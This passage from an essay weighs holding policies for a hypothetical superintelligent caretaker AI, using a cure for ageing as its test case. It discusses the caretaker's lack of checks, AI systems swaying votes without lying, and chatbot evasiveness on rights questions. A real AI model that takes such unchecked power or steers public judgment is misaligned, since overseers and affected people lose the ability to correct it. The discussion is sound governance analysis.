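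Courts and caretaker governments are also weak compared with a superintelligent caretaker. While Belgium's ministers deferred reforms, regional governments, European institutions and private companies could still solve problems. A judge who refuses an injunction leaves the parties free to negotiate. If a superintelligent caretaker withholds its cure and also prevents rival machines from developing one, there may be nobody else who can help. Its greater power is a reason for it to give more aid than a caretaker government would, but also to be more careful about lasting changes, since nobody could resist a bad one.

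Most importantly, judges and ministers answer to other people. A party can appeal against an interim injunction or ask the judge to end it, and Posner counted it against Hospital Products that the company had never asked the judge to do so. Belgium's parliament could refuse to fund the outgoing ministers or to support their decision on Libya. A superintelligent caretaker has no such check unless its designers build one before it gains power.

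The Australian guidance treats weaker accountability as a reason for restraint, and by that reasoning a superintelligent caretaker should be more restrained than any minister. But ministers who defer a decision leave it to successors whom voters can remove, while the caretaker leaves it to a verdict that it produces and carries out itself. The woman of 84 cannot appeal to a court while she waits, or vote on how long the wait should last.

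## Holding policies designed to be as neutral as possible

Every holding policy benefits some people more than others, so nobody can reasonably demand a perfectly neutral one. But neutrality "can be a matter of degree", as the philosopher Joseph Raz put it in a passage quoted approvingly in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025). Designers could therefore look for a policy that people with very different values would all find tolerable until the verdict. The best-known candidate is the long reflection.

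### The long reflection

William MacAskill, co-author of the Paralysis Argument, described the long reflection in two interviews in 2018. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects his main statements. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. Then perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is worth wanting before settling the stars or committing civilisation to one course. MacAskill compared this to a person thinking for at least a few minutes before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to seven hours of an 80-year life.

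MacAskill wanted to lock in as little as possible during this era. People would commit only to things that seem extremely good on almost any moral view, such as knowing more about the world, having more empathy and cooperating more. They might also end poverty along the way. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. AI systems would supply arguments for people to judge, and people would perhaps hand over some decisions gradually.

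In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes a plan for humanity in which the long reflection comes after securing its survival and before achieving its potential. According to NDPR's review, he thinks humanity could at least work out how much certainty or consensus is enough, even if ethics never yields either completely.

Ord has since explained, in a comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, that he expected the long reflection to come before superintelligence. A caretaker could still provide the conditions for a long reflection. It would guard the world, leave everything else to people, and accept whatever they eventually concluded. This policy probably has the strongest claim to being neutral enough, because the caretaker would take no side on how to live and the people affected would decide for themselves.

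The obvious drawback of a long reflection is its length. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed durations from centuries to millions of years. At the present rate, 620 billion people would die in 10,000 years.

### Securing the world already changes it

Felix Stocker (2020) argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that the long reflection can begin only after people have made many of the decisions it is supposed to examine. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Keeping the reflection going raises the same problem. Some groups would gain by breaking away early, for instance by settling the galaxy first, and each group has less reason to wait if it expects others to break away. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.

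A caretaker with decisive power could prevent it too, but that doesn't answer the objection, because giving a machine such power is an enormous political decision. When the waiting period begins, people have already lost every future in which no one holds that much power, so the holding policy can be neutral only between the futures that remain.

Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would sacrifice their own interests for distant strangers. He suggests that people might keep the reflection going if they lived long enough to see it end, but whether to extend lives that far is one of the questions they are supposed to reflect on. A caretaker with the cure for ageing has to decide this at the start. If it withholds the cure for 10,000 years, everyone who begins the reflection will die before it ends.

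In *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Robin Hanson objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people's small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would take enormous effort to reverse. Nobody voted to build cities around the car, for example, but rebuilding them all would now take generations. Hanson thinks stopping such change for centuries would require far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear wars or pandemics.

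He adds that the control would change people's values. They would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the era required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever. This is a serious problem for neutrality toward the verdict, because people who have learned to like a static world would be biased toward keeping it.

Another objection is that a society that stopped trying new things would stagnate intellectually. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay by someone who works at the research organisation Forethought, argued that each step in a long chain of reasoning may contain a mistake, and that people catch such mistakes by trying things in the world. The reader concluded that moral reflection should accompany expansion into space and not delay it much. The point is plausible for ordinary life too, since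 a community that debated marriage for a thousand years without letting anyone marry would probably not become wise about it.

### The defenders' replies

Ord says Hanson is attacking a straw man, since neither Ord nor MacAskill proposed banning every new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy, and people could adopt each one as soon as they had judged it worthwhile. Ord is also wary of formally structuring the reflection, because humanity has made moral progress for about 3,000 years through a messy mixture of philosophy, politics and religion.

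This reply largely answers the charge of stagnation, but someone still has to decide what counts as radical. The cure for ageing falls somewhere between a better heart drug, which clearly isn't radical, and settling the galaxy, which clearly is. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord's examples of potentially irreversible actions include genetically improving human biology. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* also reports that supporters of the long reflection propose holding off on transhumanist enhancement, the use of technology to exceed ordinary human limits. Restoring an 84-year-old woman's health is medicine, but letting her live for a thousand years may be enhancement. On Ord's version, people could at least approve the cure in the first year without waiting to settle everything else.

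*For A Deep Reflection* responds to the problem of length. Once AI can do intellectual work, it might make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. The essay's case for reflecting at all is that past societies would have made terrible mistakes on a cosmic scale. If people had reached the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and today they might take factory farming. The argument doesn't require objective moral truths, only that careful thought usually improves decisions. (The phrase "deep reflection" has an earlier and broader use. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, applies it to a comprehensive study of whatever matters most for reaching the best achievable future.)

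A reflection of five years would reduce deaths from 620 billion to 310 million, but it would weaken the feature that made the long reflection look neutral. If AI systems do a thousand years of moral philosophy in five, most people can read only summaries, and whoever chooses the summaries will greatly influence what people conclude. A deep reflection is then much like an extrapolation procedure, and the caretaker still needs a holding policy for the five years.

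Dai doubts that time is the main thing people lack. He thinks they are bad at philosophy, overconfident about it, preoccupied with status and easy to manipulate, and that correcting these flaws would take a long time and might fail. He hopes to preserve the conditions in which humanity has made progress, without giving "anyone or anything" the power to derail it permanently. A caretaker has that power from the first day, so Dai's view is mainly a reason not to create one.

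MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, which he sets out in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future is. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still know that a good education keeps her options open. MacAskill suggests that societies have similar all-purpose goods, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe.

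MacAskill calls the list provisional, and some people would dispute it. A religious community may regard abundance as a temptation, and a conquered nation may care more about recovering its land than avoiding war. He adapted the list from John Rawls's *primary goods*, things rational people want whatever else they want. Those include health, so the cure for ageing is arguably more neutral than material abundance.

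### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues write about how chatbots answer political questions, so their work applies to a caretaker only by analogy. They argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, since moderate views are political too, and that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. Nobody can fully check for neutrality either, because effects are uncertain and a decision-maker's intentions are hidden. They grant that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance.

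They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality and compare them on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. For example, a chatbot might refuse to answer, give everyone the same answer, mirror each user's views or disclose its biases. Refusal, the closest equivalent of non-intervention, passes on safety, clarity and fairness but fails on usefulness and control. The pass for fairness is hard to reconcile with the claim that inaction favours the stronger side. It makes some sense for a chatbot, because a user who gets no answer can ask someone else, but a patient can't do that if the caretaker has the only cure.

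Fisher and colleagues also tested several older language models. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions they thought deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. These figures are rough, since GPT-4o classified the answers and a human check of small samples found 75% agreement with its classifications. Still, a caretaker with the same habit might treat whether to feed a starving child as open to debate.

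### Relief only on request

Under this design, the caretaker announces what help it can give and gives it to anyone who requests it for themselves. The woman of 84 asks for the cure and gets it, while her neighbour, who believes in a natural lifespan, doesn't ask and goes on ageing. The best argument for the design is that the caretaker needs no opinion about whether longer lives are better, because each patient decides.

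The caretaker must still choose what help to offer and who can ask for it. It would presumably turn down a dictator who wanted help finding his critics. Three-year-olds and people with advanced dementia need someone else to ask on their behalf. Farmed animals can't ask at all, so the caretaker would ignore their suffering unless people may make requests for them.

The cure also affects people who never asked for it. If it prevents 40 million deaths a year, about 400 million more people will be alive after ten years. That is 5% of a population of eight billion, which societies could probably manage. Over the 200 years that Goertzel allowed his AI Nanny, it would add about eight billion people, not counting their additional children. Someone would then have to limit births, settle new places or produce far more food, which are the kinds of large decisions that were supposed to be postponed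 until the verdict.

A reader of Hanson's post suggested extending life by 10,000 years before considering irreversible immortality, and using that time to decide about the next million. A caretaker could similarly offer ten years of treatment at a time. People could then reconsider every ten years, though those who wanted to continue would probably always outnumber those who wanted to stop.

Longer lives also delay inheritance. Suppose the woman's daughter is 60 and expected to inherit her house soon. She may now have to wait decades, but she can take the cure herself and have more years to earn the money for a house. People with no property could do worse, because owners who don't die can keep collecting rent from them indefinitely. Governments could correct much of this through taxes, after the verdict if necessary.

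The political effects are harder to correct. Ageing rulers and judges with lifetime appointments would stay in office, and voters attached to old customs would keep voting. Democracies could introduce term limits, but dictators wouldn't. The caretaker could refuse the cure to rulers who have abolished elections, but then it would be using medicine to choose governments.

Relief on request can also bias the verdict about ageing. Suppose 120 of 200 old people want the cure and 80 would refuse it, and half of each group will die within ten years without treatment. If the caretaker withholds the cure from everyone, 60 supporters and 40 opponents survive, so supporters are still 60% of the survivors. If it offers the cure, all 120 supporters survive but only 40 opponents do, and the supporters' share rises to 75%. Recording everyone's wishes on the first day would keep this change out of the extrapolation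 procedure, but the change would still affect elections and public debate during the wait.

Asking for the cure therefore affects other people too, and these effects become much larger as the wait gets longer.

### Acting only on near-unanimous wishes

A caretaker could ask people what they want and act only where, say, 99% of them agree. Unlike CEV, this design uses people's present wishes, so it can start before any extrapolation is done. Its main attraction is that hardly anyone would have to live with an intervention based on values they reject.

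One reader of Dai's essay proposes starting with changes that "pretty much everyone" agrees are not unethical, such as ending poverty, reversing climate change and replacing factory-farmed meat with plant-based food that tastes just as good. The reader wonders in a footnote whether the last example qualifies. Ending poverty may not qualify if it means taking money from the rich, though it might if the caretaker creates new wealth.

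Agreement also depends on how the caretaker describes the wish. Nearly everyone would agree that people shouldn't die of treatable diseases, but fewer would agree that nobody should grow old. The woman gets the cure if the caretaker counts ageing as a treatable disease, but she may not if it asks about ageing specifically.

The biggest choice is what happens when people disagree. If the caretaker releases the cure only when at least 99% of people want it released, 2% of people, or 160 million, can block it for everyone else. If the caretaker instead withholds the cure only when at least 99% want it withheld, it would release the cure even if only 2% were in favour. Both rules require the same level of agreement, but they give opposite results whenever support is between 1% and 99%. Near-unanimity is therefore neutral only on questions where almost everyone agrees, because on all others the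 default determines the outcome.

The same reader also suggested tying the caretaker's limits to humanity's values as of 2026, in case an extreme ideology later took over society, but conceded that past civilisations, given the same opportunity, would probably have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives. Near-unanimous agreement on a policy doesn't prove that it is right, though it does make the policy easier to live with.

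### Only reversible interventions

A caretaker could instead do anything that it could later undo. Its mistakes would then last only until the verdict, which could still go either way. This fits MacAskill's aim of locking in as little as possible.

Taken literally, the rule allows too much. A worldwide curfew would count as reversible because the caretaker could lift it after ten years, even though nobody would get those years back. The rule also forbids too much. The caretaker could stop the woman's infusions after two years, but it couldn't undo what she did in that time, such as rewriting her will or casting a deciding vote. Designers have to specify which effects must be reversible, and for whom.

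Reversibility also declines with time. If the infusions save 40 million people a year, stopping them after one year endangers 40 million people, and stopping them after ten endangers 400 million. The caretaker could still shut down the factory, but hardly any plausible verdict would support doing so. This is a small example of Hanson's point that reversible choices can add up to an irreversible change.

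The most important choice is whether the rule applies to inaction. If it covers only interventions, the caretaker may let the woman die, although nobody can reverse her death. If it also covers inaction, letting her die breaks the rule, but saving her may break it too. The caretaker would then have to compare irreversible losses, which requires a view of what matters.

Some people would also deny that keeping humanity's options open is neutral. In an article quoted by MichaelA, Lukas Gloor considers moral views that focus on preventing terrible suffering. Their supporters worry most about futures in which events accidentally pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get control. Preserving humanity so that careful people can decide later does little about those futures. People with these views would want the caretaker to reduce the risk of vast suffering during the wait, not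 just the risk of extinction.

### Letting people vote on the holding policy

A caretaker could hold a worldwide referendum on its holding policy. This would give people some of the control that voters and courts have over human caretakers, and some of the consent that Häggström thinks any gamble with everyone's lives requires. The 84-year-old woman could vote on whether to release the cure. If most people chose to wait, she would still die, but at least the caretaker's designers would not have made the decision alone.

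Before anyone votes, someone has to decide who can vote, what the options are and how large a majority is needed. If people decide those matters by voting, someone must first decide the same matters for that earlier vote, and so on. The process can therefore begin only if somebody makes a choice that no vote has authorised.

Deciding who votes can change the result. Young children can't vote in ordinary elections, even though first aid could save many of their lives. If adults rejected first aid by 51% to 49%, giving parents an extra vote for each child might reverse the result. Using an existing institution still means choosing whose votes count and how much. In the United Nations General Assembly, each country has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts for as much as India, with about 1.4 billion.

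The order of the questions can matter just as much. Suppose the world is divided into three equal groups.

- One group wants as much help as possible, so it ranks first aid above guarding and guarding above non-intervention.
- One group wants protection but fears dependence, so it ranks guarding above non-intervention and non-intervention above first aid.
- One group wants to be left alone but thinks a machine that polices the world should at least feed people, so it ranks non-intervention above first aid and first aid above guarding.

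In votes between two options at a time, first aid beats guarding, guarding beats non-intervention, and non-intervention beats first aid, each by two to one. If people vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result.

The regress is less damaging if the result doesn't depend on these choices. The caretaker could try many reasonable electorates, wordings and voting orders, and treat a result as settled only if nearly all of them produced it. Feeding starving children would probably pass this test, but releasing the cure for ageing might not. The caretaker would still have to choose which procedures were reasonable, but that choice would matter less if it rarely changed the result.

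Even a fair vote can treat a minority badly. Fisher and colleagues list majority bias among the problems with democratic ways of guiding AI. For example, young people could vote to withhold the cure because they expect to survive the wait. If the vote took six months to organise, 31 million people would die in that time, and the caretaker would still need a holding policy for those months. Voters would also probably get much of their information from the caretaker or other AI systems, which could influence the result even without lying.

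### Publishing the policy's value assumptions

A caretaker that can't avoid value judgements can at least disclose them. It could publish how much weight it gives to deaths now, to future people and to animals, along with its reasons for waiting. Suppose it announced that it counted a farmed animal's death as 1/140 of a human death. People could then see why it wanted to act quickly and argue about the number. The best argument for this design is that the designers would have to defend their policy without claiming that it is neutral.

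Fisher and colleagues propose something similar for chatbots, a "political nutrition label". It would describe a system's leanings on different kinds of issues and their possible sources, including its training data and developers. Different countries would have different labels. Fisher and colleagues leave open what the labels should contain and whether governments, companies or users should decide. A caretaker's designers would have to answer the same questions, and they could easily fail to disclose assumptions they took for granted.

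Disclosure doesn't make a system neutral. Fisher and colleagues report that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when people know about the bias. Disclosure helps people choose between competing chatbots, but nobody can switch to a rival caretaker. Publishing the caretaker's assumptions is therefore much more useful if people can also change them, for example through a vote or an appeal.

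Publishing a holding policy can help people evade it. If the caretaker announces that it will stop only wars likely to kill more than a million people, a general may plan a war that will kill 900,000. A vaguer statement would be harder to exploit but would tell the public less.

Designers could go further and write a binding constitution for the caretaker. A short one would be easier for people to judge but would leave more for the caretaker to interpret. The drafters would also have to decide whether to put human interests first or give equal protection to every creature that can suffer.

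### How neutral are the policies?

These designs work better together. A caretaker could offer medicine on request, but require near-unanimous agreement before changing things everyone shares, such as the climate. It could also publish its assumptions, let people amend the policy by vote, and prefer measures it can end. Almost nobody would seriously object to how this arrangement handles hunger and infection.

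Under the combined policy on ageing, the neighbour who believes in a natural lifespan would still have one, while society changed around him. But the woman of 84 would die under non-intervention. The combined policy isn't neutral between them, but he would give up much less under it than she would under non-intervention.

In the table below, "good" means any remaining bias is small or fairly easy to correct, "partial" means the policy is neutral in some important ways but not in others, and "poor" means it clearly favours one side. The grades for freezing assume that the caretaker preserves the pattern of births and deaths. The grades for relief on request assume that the caretaker also guards against catastrophes.

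| Policy | Aim | Justification | Effect | Toward the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-intervention | Good: the aim can be simply to avoid mistakes | Partial: it ranks no way of life, but needs a disputed view of harm or risk | Poor: the old, the sick and the poor lose most | Poor: people die before the verdict can help them, and a catastrophe could prevent any verdict |
| Guarding | Good: it protects everyone's future, whatever they value | Partial: someone must explain why a civilisation's loss counts and one woman's death doesn't | Poor: it prevents shared disasters but leaves the same people to die | Partial: it makes a verdict likelier, but many people won't live to see it |
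| Freezing | Partial: the aim may be public order or the protection of present customs | Poor: it treats the first day's arrangements as worth keeping | Poor: it favours those already in power and may suppress a human cure | Poor: people may come to prefer a static world |
| First aid | Good: it keeps people alive to pursue their own aims | Partial: nearly everyone accepts relief from hunger, but ageing is disputed | Partial: it helps the worst off most, but may leave the old to die | Partial: more people survive to see the verdict, but they may become dependent on the caretaker |
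| Relief on request | Good: it serves each patient's own aims | Good: patients judge the value of longer life for themselves, though someone must decide what to offer | Partial: people can refuse, but inheritance, politics and population still change | Partial: people who ask for help survive, but those who refuse it die and lose influence |
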